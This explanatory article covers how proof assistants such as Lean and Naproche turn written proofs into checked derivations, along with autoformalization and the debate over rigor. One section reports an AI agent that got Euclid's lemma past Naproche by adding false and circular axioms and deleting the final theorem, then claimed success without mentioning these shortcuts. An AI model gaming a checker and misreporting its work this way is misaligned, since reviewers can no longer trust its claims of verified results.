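# Written proofs and fully explicit derivations: machine checking of AI-written mathematics and code

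## What written proofs leave out and how a proof checker works

A mathematical proof in a journal is prose with formulas. The author writes down the steps a trained reader needs and skips those the reader can supply. A proof assistant, or proof checker, is software that accepts a proof only if every line follows from earlier lines by a rule on a fixed list. Lean, Isabelle and Rocq are well-known examples. Before one of them can check a written proof, a mathematician or an AI system has to fill in the steps the author skipped.

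The customary example is the proof that √2 is irrational, meaning that no fraction of whole numbers equals it. Wiedijk, in *The Seventeen Provers of the World*, set an informal version beside formal ones in seventeen different systems. A textbook version goes roughly like this:

> Suppose √2 is rational. Then √2 = a/b, and without loss of generality a/b is in lowest terms. Squaring gives a² = 2b², so a is even, say a = 2c. Then b² = 2c², and similarly b is even. This contradicts the choice of a/b.

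Anyone with school algebra can follow this, but much of what makes it correct goes unsaid.

### What the author leaves to the reader

The author never says what kind of object each letter stands for. Here a, b and c are whole numbers, a/b is rational, and √2 is real. "Even" makes sense only for whole numbers, so somewhere between the first line and the third the argument moves from one number system to another. Readers make this move without noticing, but in Lean the natural numbers, integers, rationals and reals are separate data types, and the chapter *Number Theory* of the textbook *Mathematics in Lean* calls going back and forth between them "a headache". If √2 were a quotient of two integers, it would obviously also be a quotient of two natural numbers, but proving even that formally takes some effort.

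Written proofs also leave out side conditions. The denominator b must not be zero, because a/b would then be undefined. Makarius Wenzel's Isabelle version, which the research group Trustworthy Systems prints alongside a prose one, has to state "n ≠ 0" and "coprime m n" explicitly. The second condition means that m and n have no common factor except 1, so m/n is in lowest terms. Different proofs need different conditions. Another proof relies on counting how often the prime 2 occurs as a factor on each side of a² = 2b², which is an even number of times on the left and an odd number on the right. That argument works only if a and b are not zero, because zero has no factorization into primes.

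Authors also use theorems, sometimes without naming them. If a² = 2b², then a² is clearly even, but concluding that a is even requires the theorem that a prime that divides a product divides one of the factors. The corresponding step can fail for numbers that are not prime, since 4 divides 6² = 36 but does not divide 6. In a research paper, the theorem behind such a step may have several hypotheses, and the reader has to check that all of them hold.

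"Similarly" is harmless here, because the argument for a still works when the reader replaces a² = 2b² with b² = 2c². In general, a writer who uses the word is claiming that an earlier argument still works after a change of letters, and somebody has to check that it does.

The phrase "without loss of generality", which Hendrickson, in *The square root of 2 is irrational*, uses at the same point, stands for a small theorem: dividing top and bottom by their greatest common divisor puts any fraction in lowest terms. More often the phrase appeals to a symmetry. Harrison, in *Without Loss of Generality*, takes Schur's inequality as his example, which holds for all nonnegative real numbers a, b, c and whole numbers k ≥ 0:

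```
0 ≤ aᵏ(a−b)(a−c) + bᵏ(b−a)(b−c) + cᵏ(c−a)(c−b)
```

A proof of an inequality that is symmetric in a, b and c typically begins by assuming, "without loss of generality", that a ≤ b ≤ c. Three numbers can be ordered in six ways, and the proof treats only one. The other five follow because exchanging the letters leaves the inequality unchanged. Justifying the symmetry can take a lot of work. Harrison quotes the mathematician Thomas Hales, who needed nearly a hundred lemmas to show that the symmetries in a geometric proof preserve all the relevant structures. Some authors omit the phrase. In Book I, Proposition 6 of the *Elements*, Euclid has two unequal sides and lets AB be the greater. Mao, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?*, had to recognize this step as a tacit "without loss of generality".

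Finally, written proofs leave the conventions of their field unstated. For example, √ means the positive root, and "ring" in commutative algebra means a commutative ring. Most geometry texts don't define the angle at a point when one of the other two points coincides with it, but the proof assistant HOL Light has to assign a value, and its definition gives π/2.

Authors omit all this on purpose. The usual reason, given in Breaking Math's newsletter article on the history of Lean, *The Mathematicians Who Bet Their Careers on a Microsoft Side Project*, is that a proof with every assumption and step written out would be unreadable. For *Acceptable gaps in mathematical proofs*, Andersen (2020) interviewed mathematicians about how they referee papers and concluded that mathematicians often leave gaps intentionally and that refereeing limits the number of certain kinds of gaps.

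But authors do not always omit steps for the reader's convenience. *Deep Disagreement in Mathematics* (2022) summarizes the philosopher Don Fallis's classification of gaps. In an enthymematic gap, the author has worked through the missing steps but omitted them. In an untraversed gap, the author never verified them. In an inferential gap, the conclusion does not follow in the way the author intended, which is always a mistake. The three can look alike on paper because the reader sees only a missing step.

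Proof graders therefore need a policy on which gaps to accept. The policy in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) allows omitted routine algebra and well-known theorems cited without proof. It counts an unjustified "by symmetry" or a missing case as an error if the rest of the proof depends on it and a competent reader could not fill it in by standard methods.

### Sequents, rules and derivations

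Logicians have a notation that keeps assumptions in view. A sequent is an expression Γ ⊢ A, read "from the assumptions Γ, A follows". Here are two sequents about whole numbers a and c:

```
a = 2c  ⊢  a is even
        ⊢  a is even
```

The upper one is correct. The lower one has no assumptions, so it would make every whole number even.

An inference rule is a pattern that permits a new sequent once certain others are in place. The best-known rule is modus ponens, in which the arrow means "if … then":

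```
from   Γ ⊢ A → B   and   Γ ⊢ A
infer  Γ ⊢ B
```

A and B can be any statements. A program can apply the rule just by comparing the shapes of expressions, without using the meaning of "even number".

A formal derivation is a list of such lines in which each one follows from earlier lines by a rule. A very short one:

```
1.  b ≠ 0 and a² = 2b²  ⊢  b ≠ 0 and a² = 2b²   (an assumption follows from itself)
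2.  b ≠ 0 and a² = 2b²  ⊢  a² = 2b²             (from line 1: "A and B" gives B)
```

Some checkers work at this level of detail, though nobody would print it in a paper. Harrison's *A Mizar Mode for HOL* explains that all inference in the proof assistant HOL ultimately reduces to very simple rules, and that programs built on top of these rules make the system usable.

### From source code to a checked proof

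With Lean the author begins by writing source code, which contains definitions, the statement of a theorem and some instructions for proving it. The blog post *My First Lean 4 Proof the Irrationality of Sqrt 2* (2026) has a complete example. Its theorem is that no coprime natural numbers m and n satisfy 2m² = n², and one line of the proof reads:

```
have h2n : 2 ∣ n ^ 2 := ⟨m ^ 2, by linarith⟩
```

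This introduces an intermediate claim, labelled h2n, that 2 divides n². Proving it requires a number whose double is n², and the author supplies m². The author then uses `linarith` to prove the remaining equation, n² = 2m². `linarith` is a tactic, a program that builds a piece of a proof, and it handles linear equations and inequalities.

Lean then parses the text and elaborates it. According to Lean's *Elaboration and Compilation*, elaboration translates the convenient language that people write into a much simpler core language in which everything is explicit. For the line above, the elaborator works out that 2 is a natural number rather than a real number, finds the matching definitions of multiplication and power, runs `linarith` and inserts the proof it builds. The result is a proof term, a complete formal proof in the core language.

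The kernel is the small part of the system that does the final check. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, count about 8,000 lines of C++ in Lean's kernel. In Lean's logic a statement is a type, a proof is a term of that type, and the kernel checks that the term has the type it should have. It does not search for anything. If a tactic has a bug and builds a wrong term, the kernel rejects the term, so *Type Checking in Lean 4* counts tactics as code that nobody needs to trust. Nobody needs to trust an AI system that writes proofs either. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), demonstrates the check in *Lean* on the statement that 3 is odd, where "odd" means equal to 2k + 1 for some k. Lean accepts the proof with k = 1 and rejects it with k = 2. Rocq's *Core language* describes the same division between tactics that build a term and a kernel that verifies it. Lean also has independent kernels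 written in other programming languages, to guard against bugs in any one of them.

Much of the work of writing a formal proof goes into proof obligations, statements that need a proof before the proof assistant accepts a step. Harrison shows how "without loss of generality" produces one. He proved a general theorem in HOL Light that if a property of three real numbers still holds after swapping the first two or the last two, and holds whenever x ≤ y ≤ z, then it holds for all x, y and z. To apply this theorem to Schur's inequality, he had to prove the case a ≤ b ≤ c, which the textbook proof covers, and the symmetry of the inequality, which is treated as evident in the textbook. A single automatic command proved the symmetry, using the fact that the order and grouping of terms in a sum or product do not matter.

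Researchers also call it elaboration when a person or an AI model expands a written step. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) defines elaborating a step as giving a more detailed derivation that keeps the original line of reasoning and ends in the same assertion. It treats a step as suspect if no valid expansion is found.

### Statements, "sorry", axioms and Mathlib

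Stating a theorem in Lean is not the same as proving it. A user can define and name the statement 2 + 2 = 5, and Lean will accept the definition, because a false statement is still a statement. *Did you prove it?*, the Lean community's guidelines for people who believe they have a verified proof, warns against confusing a statement with a proof. It also warns that a complicated formula named `TheRiemannHypothesis` may not be the Riemann hypothesis.

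An author can also leave gaps in a Lean proof by writing the word `sorry` in place of a missing proof. This lets them outline an argument and fill it in later. A sketch of the √2 proof in *Number Theory* has five `sorry` placeholders, left as exercises for the student. An author can forget to replace one, and Lean's editor puts a double check mark beside a finished theorem even when it relies on another theorem whose proof is still `sorry`.

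The Lean manual's remedy is a command that lists every axiom behind a theorem. An axiom is a statement that the system accepts without proof. Any `sorry` in the proof, or in a result it relies on, appears in the list as `sorryAx`. The list also includes any axioms that users have added, which may be false. A clean list contains at most three standard axioms. Propositional extensionality makes two statements equal if each implies the other. Quotient soundness makes equivalent objects equal once they are grouped, much as 1/2 and 2/4 become one number. Choice supplies an element of any nonempty collection without specifying which. The blog's √2 theorem depends on exactly these three.

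Theorems that a written proof merely cites must exist somewhere in formal form. For Lean, that is mostly in Mathlib, the main human-reviewed library of formal mathematics. Freer and Subramanian report that in March 2026 it held 266,437 theorems and 127,144 definitions from 772 contributors. The blog's proof cites Mathlib's general theorem about primes and powers by name instead of proving from scratch that a number with an even square is even.

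A kernel cannot check whether a formal statement says what its author meant. Mathlib's maintainers have checked by hand that its versions of Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann hypothesis are correct translations. For a theorem that Mathlib does not state, the Lean community wants a Lean expert to confirm the match. Conventions often mislead readers. Mathlib's basic derivative function returns 0 wherever a function has no derivative, so Mathlib can state the rule that xᵖ has derivative p·xᵖ⁻¹ with no conditions on x or p. A reader who interprets this rule in the usual way will believe that a derivative exists where none does. The √2 theorem in the blog post is a milder case. It concerns only natural numbers and mentions neither √2 nor the rationals, so deriving "√2 is irrational" from it takes a further argument.

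### Autoformalization and its two aims

In autoformalization, an AI system translates written mathematics into a formal language. According to *LeanSide* (2026), most recent work translates only statements, and a smaller body of work attempts whole proofs. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) notes that even when Lean accepts a formal statement, the statement can mistranslate its source.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, separate two aims that share this name. The first is to find any formal proof of a theorem that is already stated correctly in Lean. The written proof is then only a source of ideas, and the AI system succeeds when Lean accepts its output without `sorry` or extra axioms. The second is to produce a faithful translation, in which the definitions and statements mean the same as in the original. If the purpose is to validate the written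 proof, the arguments must correspond too.

Euclid's Proposition 6 shows how much a formal proof can differ from a written proof of the same theorem. The theorem is that a triangle with two equal angles has two equal sides. Euclid supposes that AB is longer than AC, cuts off a piece DB equal to AC, and concludes that a smaller triangle equals the larger one that contains it, which is absurd. Mao and colleagues show a Lean proof that reflects the triangle onto a copy of itself in one main step and never constructs the point D. Lean accepts this proof, and it is valid, but checking it does not check Euclid's reasoning. Mao and colleagues' own system, Pistis, instead matches formal steps to Euclid's sentences in order.

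Translating the argument is harder, partly because written proofs omit steps. *Translating Informal Proofs into Formal Proofs Using a Chain of States* (2025) observes that they tend to move from one implication to the next without specifying the intermediate results. Lean, however, requires an explicit record of what is known and what remains to be proved at each point. Mao and colleagues think a formal proof cannot be completely faithful to the original, because one that copied every gap would not pass the checker.

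AI systems now produce proofs faster than people can referee them, which makes all of this more than a specialist's concern. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* reports that in early 2026 a 23-year-old with ChatGPT and Lean solved Erdős Problem 1196, which had been open for 60 years, in just over 80 minutes of computing time. By October OpenAI had announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can blow up in finite time, a question on the Clay Mathematics Institute's list of Millennium Prize Problems. The company published a paper of more than ninety pages with a repository of Lean code. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the code shows the theorem is correct, but say the written proof still needs the same peer review as any other.

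## Rebuilding a textbook proof step by step

The proof that n + 0 = n for every natural number n is short enough to follow all the way from prose to a checked derivation. The statement needs a proof because of how some textbooks define addition. They start with 0 and a successor function S, where S(n) is the next number after n, and give two rules:

```
0 + n = n
S(m) + n = S(m + n)
```

The first rule covers a zero on the left of the plus sign but not on the right, and the author hasn't yet proved that the order doesn't matter. The written proof uses induction. It proves the claim for 0 and then shows that if the claim holds for one number, it holds for the next.

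> For n = 0, the first rule gives 0 + 0 = 0. Now suppose n + 0 = n. Then S(n) + 0 = S(n + 0) = S(n), by the second rule and the induction hypothesis.

*Autoformalizations in Naproche with Large Language Models* (Wirtz, 2026), a bachelor's thesis from the University of Bonn, takes this lemma from a set of lecture notes and rebuilds it for Naproche, a proof checker whose input looks like English.

### The proof in controlled English

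Naproche reads ForTheL (Formal Theory Language), a restricted mathematical English with a fixed grammar. Here is the proof, slightly shortened and with one variable renamed. The sign `!=` means ≠, and "the thesis" is what remains to be proved at that point.

```
Lemma Plus0. For every element n of N (n + 0 = n).
Proof by induction on n.
  Let n be an element of N.
  Case n = 0.
    0 + 0 = 0 (by 0Plus).
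    Then we have the thesis.
  End.
  Case n != 0.
    Take an element k of N such that S k = n (by 0S).
    (S k) + 0 = S (k + 0) (by P0, SPlus).
    S (k + 0) = S k.
    Then we have the thesis.
  End.
QED.
```

Twelve short sections come before the lemma. Four introduce the set N, the number 0, the function S and the operation +. The other eight state axioms, including the two rules for addition.

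Most of the differences from the lecture notes come from induction. The induction axiom in the notes covers all properties of numbers, but ForTheL is first-order, so its statements can range over all numbers but not over all properties. Wirtz therefore uses ForTheL's built-in strong induction, which proves a claim for n by assuming it holds for every smaller number. This requires an ordering, written ≺, so Wirtz adds the axiom n ≺ S(n). Strong induction also starts from a number n rather than a successor S(n), so Wirtz adds another axiom, 0S, that every number except 0 has a predecessor. Both axioms are true of the natural numbers, but neither is in the notes. The first has the same label as the induction axiom it replaces, so a reader who compared only the labels would miss the change.

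### The proof obligations

Naproche turns the text into sequents that an automatic prover has to establish. In the list below, Γ stands for the twelve opening sections, the assumption that n is in N, and the induction hypothesis that p + 0 = p for every p in N with p ≺ n.

```
1.  Γ, n = 0                      ⊢  0 + 0 = 0
2.  Γ, n = 0, 0 + 0 = 0           ⊢  n + 0 = n
3.  Γ, n ≠ 0                      ⊢  some k in N has S(k) = n
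4.  Γ, n ≠ 0, k in N, S(k) = n    ⊢  S(k) + 0 = S(k + 0)
5.  as in 4, plus the claim of 4  ⊢  S(k + 0) = S(k)
6.  as in 5, plus the claim of 5  ⊢  n + 0 = n
7.  Γ                             ⊢  n + 0 = n  or  n = 0  or  n ≠ 0
```

Lines 1, 4 and 5 are the three equations in the written proof. The other four lines are not in the written proof. Lines 2 and 6 transfer the result from 0 and from S(k) back to n, line 3 produces the predecessor, and line 7 shows that the two cases cover every number.

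Lines 4 and 5 also contain conditions that the prose omits. The second rule for addition holds only for elements of N, so line 4 needs the fact that 0 is in N. The notes cite only the rule, but the ForTheL text must also cite the axiom P0. Line 1 has the same condition, but there it follows from the assumptions that n is in N and n = 0. The written proof justifies line 5 "by the induction hypothesis", which covers only numbers below n, so the prover first has to show k ≺ n. This follows from k ≺ S(k) and S(k) = n. ForTheL has no way to cite an induction hypothesis, so the prover has to find it among the assumptions.

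Wirtz's complete derivation is longer. It has thirty numbered sequents, even though it covers most of the axioms only briefly. Many of the thirty are trivial because only the statement "true" remains to be shown.

A Lean version is shorter:

```
inductive N where
  | zero : N
  | succ : N → N

def plus : N → N → N
  | .zero,   n => n
  | .succ m, n => .succ (plus m n)

theorem plus_zero (n : N) : plus n .zero = n := by
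  induction n with
  | zero => rfl
  | succ m ih => rw [plus, ih]
```

The first block defines the numbers, and Lean derives ordinary induction from that definition, so the author doesn't need to add an ordering or a predecessor axiom. In the base case, `rfl` computes the left side and checks that it equals the right. In the other case, `rw` rewrites first with the definition of addition and then with the induction hypothesis `ih`, the same two reasons given in the written proof. Lean confirms that 0 is in N when it checks types, so the proof doesn't need a step for it. The example needs its own definition of addition because Lean's built-in version recurses on the second number, which makes n + 0 = n true by definition and means that 0 + n = n is the statement that needs induction.

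### When a text counts as correct

The rules by which Naproche gets from sentences to sequents are called the Calculus of Text Correctness. Wirtz takes them from Verchinine, Lyaletski and colleagues (2008), in *On Correctness of Mathematical Texts*, and from Andrei Paskevich's description of ForTheL. The calculus follows a reader through the text. At each point it records the context Γ (what the reader has accepted so far), the thesis G (what remains to be proved) and the text still to come. The next item in the text determines what happens:

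| Next item | What has to be checked | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| An axiom F | Nothing | F joins Γ |
| "Let x be …" or "Assume F" | For some new thesis G′, proving G′ under the assumption F is enough for G | F joins Γ, and the thesis becomes G′ |
| A claim F with its own proof | That proof establishes F from Γ, and F together with some G′ implies G | F joins Γ, and the thesis becomes G′ |
| "Take x such that F" | Such an x exists, and F together with some G′ that does not mention x implies G | F joins Γ, and the thesis becomes G′ |
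| "Case F" with its own proof | That proof establishes G from Γ and F | "F implies G" joins Γ, and the thesis becomes "G or F" |
| Nothing left | Γ ⊢ G | The branch is finished |

If the thesis is "A and B" and the author proves A, the new thesis can be B. If the thesis is "A implies B" and the author assumes A, the new thesis can also be B. A sub-proof follows the same rules, with its own claim as the thesis. The rule for cases makes the thesis weaker, which looks odd at first. After the case n = 0, the thesis of the lemma is "n + 0 = n or n = 0", and after the second case it is the three-part statement in line 7. If the author had forgotten the second case, the prover would have to show "n + 0 = n or n = 0" without help from the text.

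A text counts as logically correct if these rules lead from an empty context through the whole text and every check succeeds. Wirtz proves that the calculus is sound, meaning that if it accepts a text with thesis G in context Γ, then G follows from Γ in ordinary first-order logic together with the induction principle. The proof treats each rule in turn and assumes that the underlying logic has eleven standard rules such as modus ponens. For a case distinction, for example, the sub-proof shows that F implies G and the rest of the text shows "G or F", so G holds in either case.

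Completeness is nearly trivial, because the last row of the table accepts G with no proof text if the underlying prover can derive G from Γ directly. In another sense the calculus is deliberately incomplete, because a text that gives a faulty proof of a true lemma can fail. A reviewer would want this, since the aim is to check the proof as well as the theorem.

In practice, acceptance also depends on how good the prover is. Naproche settles simple obligations itself and sends harder ones to an external program, by default E. E has a time limit of several seconds, so a correct step can fail because it is too big. In the slides *Naproche* (2025), Koepke, who supervised Wirtz's thesis, shows how big a step can be. The whole proof that every natural number other than 0 and 1 has a prime divisor is "by induction". Naproche adds the induction hypothesis to the statement, and E finds the rest. Without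 those two words, E fails. E returns a yes or a no to Naproche, whereas a Lean tactic must produce a proof term for the kernel to recheck, so Naproche users have to trust more software.

### A false proof that 1 = 2

Every obligation for n + 0 = n has a proof. In this old schoolroom trick one of them doesn't:

```
1.  a = b                          assumption
2.  a² = ab                        multiply by a
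3.  a² − b² = ab − b²              subtract b²
4.  (a + b)(a − b) = b(a − b)      factor
5.  a + b = b                      cancel a − b
6.  2b = b                         replace a by b
7.  2 = 1                          cancel b
```

The rule for cancelling has two premises, and the prose mentions only one of them:

```
from   Γ ⊢ xz = yz   and   Γ ⊢ z ≠ 0
infer  Γ ⊢ x = y
```

At line 5 the checker therefore requires a proof of Γ ⊢ a − b ≠ 0. But Γ contains a = b, which gives Γ ⊢ a − b = 0, so the obligation is provable only if the assumptions contradict each other. On paper, the cancellation of b at line 7 looks just as valid as the one at line 5. It has a gap of the same form, since it requires b ≠ 0, but that gap is easy to repair by assuming b ≠ 0 at the start.

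Writing "divide both sides by a − b" instead would not help. Lean defines division by zero as 0, but its rule for simplifying (a + b)(a − b)/(a − b) to a + b still requires a − b ≠ 0.

The checker reports only that a goal is unproved, not whether it is false or merely hard to prove. A counterexample shows that the goal is false, and here a = b = 1 is one. Isabelle's Nitpick tool searches for counterexamples automatically. *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Pasetto, 2026) describes courses in which students run Nitpick alongside a tool that searches for proofs.

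### Two texts written by an AI system

An author who can't prove an obligation can instead declare the missing statement an axiom. This happened in the first of two experiments in Wirtz's thesis. Both used OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex as an agent that could read Naproche's example files, write text and run the checker any number of times. Wirtz removed existing formalizations of the target theorems and gave the agent one prompt per experiment.

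The first task was to prove Euclid's lemma, the fact about primes and products that the √2 proof relies on. The agent had to follow Wikipedia's proof by induction, which proves the more general result that if n divides ab and has no common factor with a other than 1, then n divides b. The file had to be self-contained, so the agent also had to choose the axioms of arithmetic.

Its first draft had the right outline. It even included the case a = 0, which Wikipedia skips with a "without loss of generality". But three of its axioms simply asserted the algebra at the heart of the proof. One of them reads, in ordinary notation:

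```
If a < n, nq = ab and b ≠ 0, then
n − a divides a(b − q),  b − q ≠ 0,  and  a(b − q) < ab.
```

Wirtz points out that this is false. With a = 0, n = 1, q = 0 and b = 1, it yields 0 < 0. Another of the three axioms, that (a − n)b < ab whenever n < a and nq = ab, is also false, since it gives 0 < 0 when b = 0. The proof uses it only where b is positive, but the agent left that condition out of the axiom.

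The checker accepted the twelfth version, about nine minutes after the start, but the repairs along the way made the text worse. When Naproche rejected the agent's syntax for "not", the agent deleted the sentences that used it, including the axiom that no number is less than itself. It also deleted the final theorem, Euclid's lemma for primes, and never put it back. Later the prover could not complete an induction step because Naproche had generated the wrong induction hypothesis. This happened because the theorem did not begin with an explicit "for all". The agent noticed that the hypothesis was the problem but did not find the cause. It added two more axioms that assert the general lemma itself for the smaller numbers that come up in the induction, so the proof assumes what it is supposed to prove. The final file has 22 axioms, five of them shortcuts of this kind. The agent's closing summary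 reported a successful verification and did not mention the shortcuts.

This is consistent with the soundness theorem, which guarantees only that the conclusion follows from the axioms. Listing the axioms, as one does in Lean, would not help much, because a Naproche author normally has to supply a foundation. *A Survey of Languages for Formalizing Mathematics* (2020) found that none of the controlled-language systems had a substantial library. An extra axiom stands out in a Lean proof built on Mathlib, but here a reviewer has to read 22 axioms and notice which ones don't belong.

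The second experiment, on the Cantor–Schröder–Bernstein theorem, went much better. By this theorem, if a map f sends distinct elements of a set x to distinct elements of a set y, and a map g does the same from y to x, then the elements of x and y can be paired off exactly. People had already written the definitions, the supporting theory and the theorem statement, so the agent had to fill in only the proof. It chose a standard construction. For any subset u of x, take the elements of y that f does not reach from u, and let H(u) be x with their images under g removed. Enlarging u never removes elements from H(u), so by the Knaster–Tarski theorem some subset X satisfies H(X) = X. The pairing uses f on X and the inverse of g on the rest of x.

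Wirtz judged the first draft, about 200 lines long, mathematically flawless. The first nine attempts failed, all because of syntax, and the tenth passed after about twelve minutes. The repairs did not change the argument, except to move one small claim to the places where the proof used it.

Wirtz concludes that such agents are reliable only when a human expert supplies the theory and the statement. The comparison is suggestive, but it rests on one run per task, and the tasks also differed in their mathematics and in how much library material was available. However, Wirtz describes the two runs as representative of a larger series with other models and theorems.

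### Lemmas, cut and explosive growth

The second proof is as short as it is because it cites the Knaster–Tarski theorem instead of proving it. Logicians express the use of a lemma with the cut rule:

```
from   Γ ⊢ A   and   Δ, A ⊢ B
infer  Γ, Δ ⊢ B
```

The cut rule combines a derivation that proves a lemma A with one that assumes A, and removes A from the assumptions of the result. The blog The Universe of Discourse (2017) gives the simplest case, which has no other assumptions: from ⊢ A and A ⊢ B, we can infer ⊢ B.

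In 1935 Gerhard Gentzen proved that any sequent of first-order logic that has a derivation with cuts also has one without them. Cut-free derivations suit automatic search because every formula in them is built from pieces of the statement to be proved, so a program never has to invent a lemma. But they can be much longer, because removing a cut means proving its lemma again wherever the proof uses it. If each lemma in a series uses the previous one twice, then after thirty layers the expanded proof contains more than a billion copies of the first lemma's proof. Lemmas containing "for all" and "there exists" can lengthen the proof far more. The usual procedure removes a lemma's logical symbols layer by layer, and each layer can make the proof exponentially taller, so the worst case is a tower of exponents, 2^(2^(2^…)), with no fixed number of levels.

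In *Don't eliminate cut* (1984), the logician George Boolos constructed a simple formula whose derivation by tableaux, a textbook method closely related to cut-free systems, has more than 2¹²⁸ characters. A derivation of the same formula in natural deduction, which permits lemmas, has fewer than 3,280 characters.

A later example of his, the "curious inference", is more extreme. It uses a property D and a function f that grows as fast as the Ackermann function, a standard example of very fast growth. The premises are that D holds of 1 and that if D holds of x, it also holds of x + 1. The conclusion is that D holds of f(5, 5). *Who Finds the Short Proof?* (2022) describes the obvious derivation, which goes from 1 to f(5, 5) one step at a time. According to Benzmüller and colleagues, the shortest cut-free first-order derivation has on the order of f(5, 5) steps, too many for anyone to write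 down in this universe. They add that first-order lemmas would not help, because the lemma needed is about all properties of numbers.

Boolos's short proof uses second-order logic, where such a lemma can be stated. Its central idea is the inductive property, one that holds of 1 and, whenever it holds of a number, also holds of the next. When a person supplies that definition, automatic provers find the remaining lemmas and finish the proof in milliseconds. Without it, they generally fail because they seldom generate lemmas of this kind.

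Wirtz uses Boolos's 1984 result to explain why Naproche does not translate a whole text into one formula for a prover. The text about n + 0 = n has such a formula, with twelve nested implications, one for each opening section, but it contains only the axioms and the lemma. Wirtz warns that including the proof steps could make it explode in size. Boolos's result is about the length of derivations rather than formulas, so it supports the warning only indirectly. Even so, a checker should keep the author's lemmas and check the text piece by piece. Proof assistants do this, which is why real formalizations come nowhere near the lengths in Boolos's result.

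### Formats between prose and full derivation

The Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn built naming into the format of Automath, the proof language he conceived in 1968. *Characteristics of de Bruijn's early proof checker Automath* (Geuvers and Nederpelt, 2022) calls it the first theorem prover that actually worked. An Automath text is a list of lines, and every line except an assumption or an axiom defines a name for something. Here is a proof, in lightly modernized notation, that if A ⊆ B and B ⊆ C then A ⊆ C. Earlier lines introduced a universe S with subsets A, B and C, a proof u of A ⊆ B and a proof v of B ⊆ C.

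```
v * x   :=  —                   :  S
x * z   :=  —                   :  x ∈ A
z * d1  :=  u x z               :  x ∈ B
z * d2  :=  v x d1              :  x ∈ C
x * d3  :=  λz:(x ∈ A). d2      :  x ∈ A ⇒ x ∈ C
v * d4  :=  λx:S. d3            :  A ⊆ C
```

The letter before the star is the most recent assumption in force and stands for the whole context Γ. A dash marks a new assumption. The third line applies u to the element x and the proof z that x is in A, which gives a proof, named d1, that x is in B. The last two lines use λ, the notation for a function, to discharge the assumptions about x. Without the names, d4 would have to contain all the earlier steps written out inside one another, which is manageable for four steps but not for a book. L. S. van Benthem Jutting translated Edmund Landau's *Grundlagen der Analysis*, a textbook on the foundations of analysis, into more than a thousand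 such lines, only 26 of which introduce axioms or undefined notions. Automath inspired the calculus of constructions, the logic behind Coq (now called Rocq).

Few mathematicians would want to write that way, and de Bruijn later designed a Mathematical Vernacular, a language with typed sets that is closer to ordinary mathematical prose but still has strict rules for forming sentences. *Symbolic Informalization* (2026) cites it alongside his survey of Automath. ForTheL has the same aim but a separate origin. *GFLean* (2024) traces it to the System for Automated Deduction, an earlier checker that translated ForTheL into first-order formulas for automatic provers. Naproche's input language is based on ForTheL.

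Language models have made another halfway format practical, in which the author writes only a structured plan. In *ProofSketcher* (Kommuru, Khanvilkar and Parekh, 2026), a language model writes a typed sketch. Each step has a label (rewrite, case split, induction or contradiction), the facts it relies on and a precise goal. The model may leave holes, but it must state the missing formula for each one. A small kernel then expands every step into sequents by fixed rules. For example, a split on a condition c becomes two obligations, one with c added to Γ and the other with "not c" added. The kernel proves each obligation itself or passes it to an outside solver, which must return a certificate that a small trusted program can check.

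When an obligation fails, the kernel returns the step, its context and one of four causes: a missing lemma, a failed instantiation, an invalid rewrite or an unsatisfied precondition. The false proof that 1 = 2 would fail at line 5 with an unsatisfied precondition. The model then edits only the failed step. In the Euclid experiment, the agent also got messages from the checker, but it could add axioms until the errors stopped. A ProofSketcher model can't do that, because the system accepts a theorem only after every hole has a proof.

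Kommuru and colleagues report that the system proved 92% of the problems in miniF2F, a collection of competition-style mathematics, against 89% for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which writes complete Lean proofs. On ProofNet, which is closer to university textbooks, the figures were 45% and 37%. These comparisons are between whole systems, so they don't isolate the effect of the sketch format. A sketch has to be detailed enough for the solvers to prove its obligations, but if it is too detailed, the model might as well write the full formal proof. Besides the kernel, users have to trust the program that translates obligations into the solver's language to preserve their meaning. Kommuru and colleagues call this layer a common source of subtle unsoundness.

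## The dispute over whether a written proof stands for a formal derivation

Wirtz could rebuild the proof that n + 0 = n because the written version already contained the argument. Many mathematicians think that any correct proof in a journal likewise stands for a formal derivation that somebody could write out. Philosophers call this the standard view. If it is right, a derivation that Lean has accepted is as good as a proof can get. Critics reply that the standard view misdescribes both what proofs are for and why mathematicians believe them.

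### What "could" means

In *Mathematical Rigor and Proof*, Hamami (2019) traces the standard view to the mathematician Saunders Mac Lane and to Bourbaki, a group of mathematicians who published under one name. Mac Lane's ideal was a proof written entirely in the language of set theory, with every inference made by a stated rule. Since practically nobody writes such proofs, he settled for a sketch detailed enough to allow a "routine translation" into one. In Bourbaki's account, a mathematician stops adding detail when translation would be "no more than an exercise of patience".

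Hamami examines what makes a translation routine. Mac Lane's dissertation of 1934 listed twenty or twenty-five standard moves, such as substituting a definition, or naming an object once the proof has shown that one exists. Many proofs can then be shortened to a list of the moves to make. Hamami distinguishes how mathematicians actually judge a proof to be rigorous from the condition it ought to meet, which is that someone can routinely translate it into a formal derivation. The standard view depends on what he calls the conformity thesis, that any proof mathematicians judge to be rigorous also meets this condition. He thinks the view survives most of the published criticism, but admits that evidence about how mathematicians judge proofs could undermine it. *Rigor and formalization* (2024) objects that his reconstruction rests on controversial assumptions about knowledge and the mind.

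The system also affects how routine a translation is. For example, the proof that n + 0 = n needed fewer changes in Lean than in Naproche.

Avigad (2019), in *Reliability of mathematical inference*, makes the weaker claim that if a proof is correct, someone can turn it into a derivation "with enough work". According to Weatherall and Wolfson (2026), in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, Avigad would not call this translation, because the work may include filling gaps and correcting errors. Avigad also raises a problem for his own side. One wrong step invalidates a derivation, so if a reader has a 1% chance of misjudging each step, the chance of judging a hundred steps correctly is about 37%, and for four hundred steps it is below 2%. Leaving steps out should make this worse, yet mathematicians judge proofs fairly reliably. Avigad's explanation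 is that mathematicians have ways of achieving this reliability, partly through methods that tolerate small errors.

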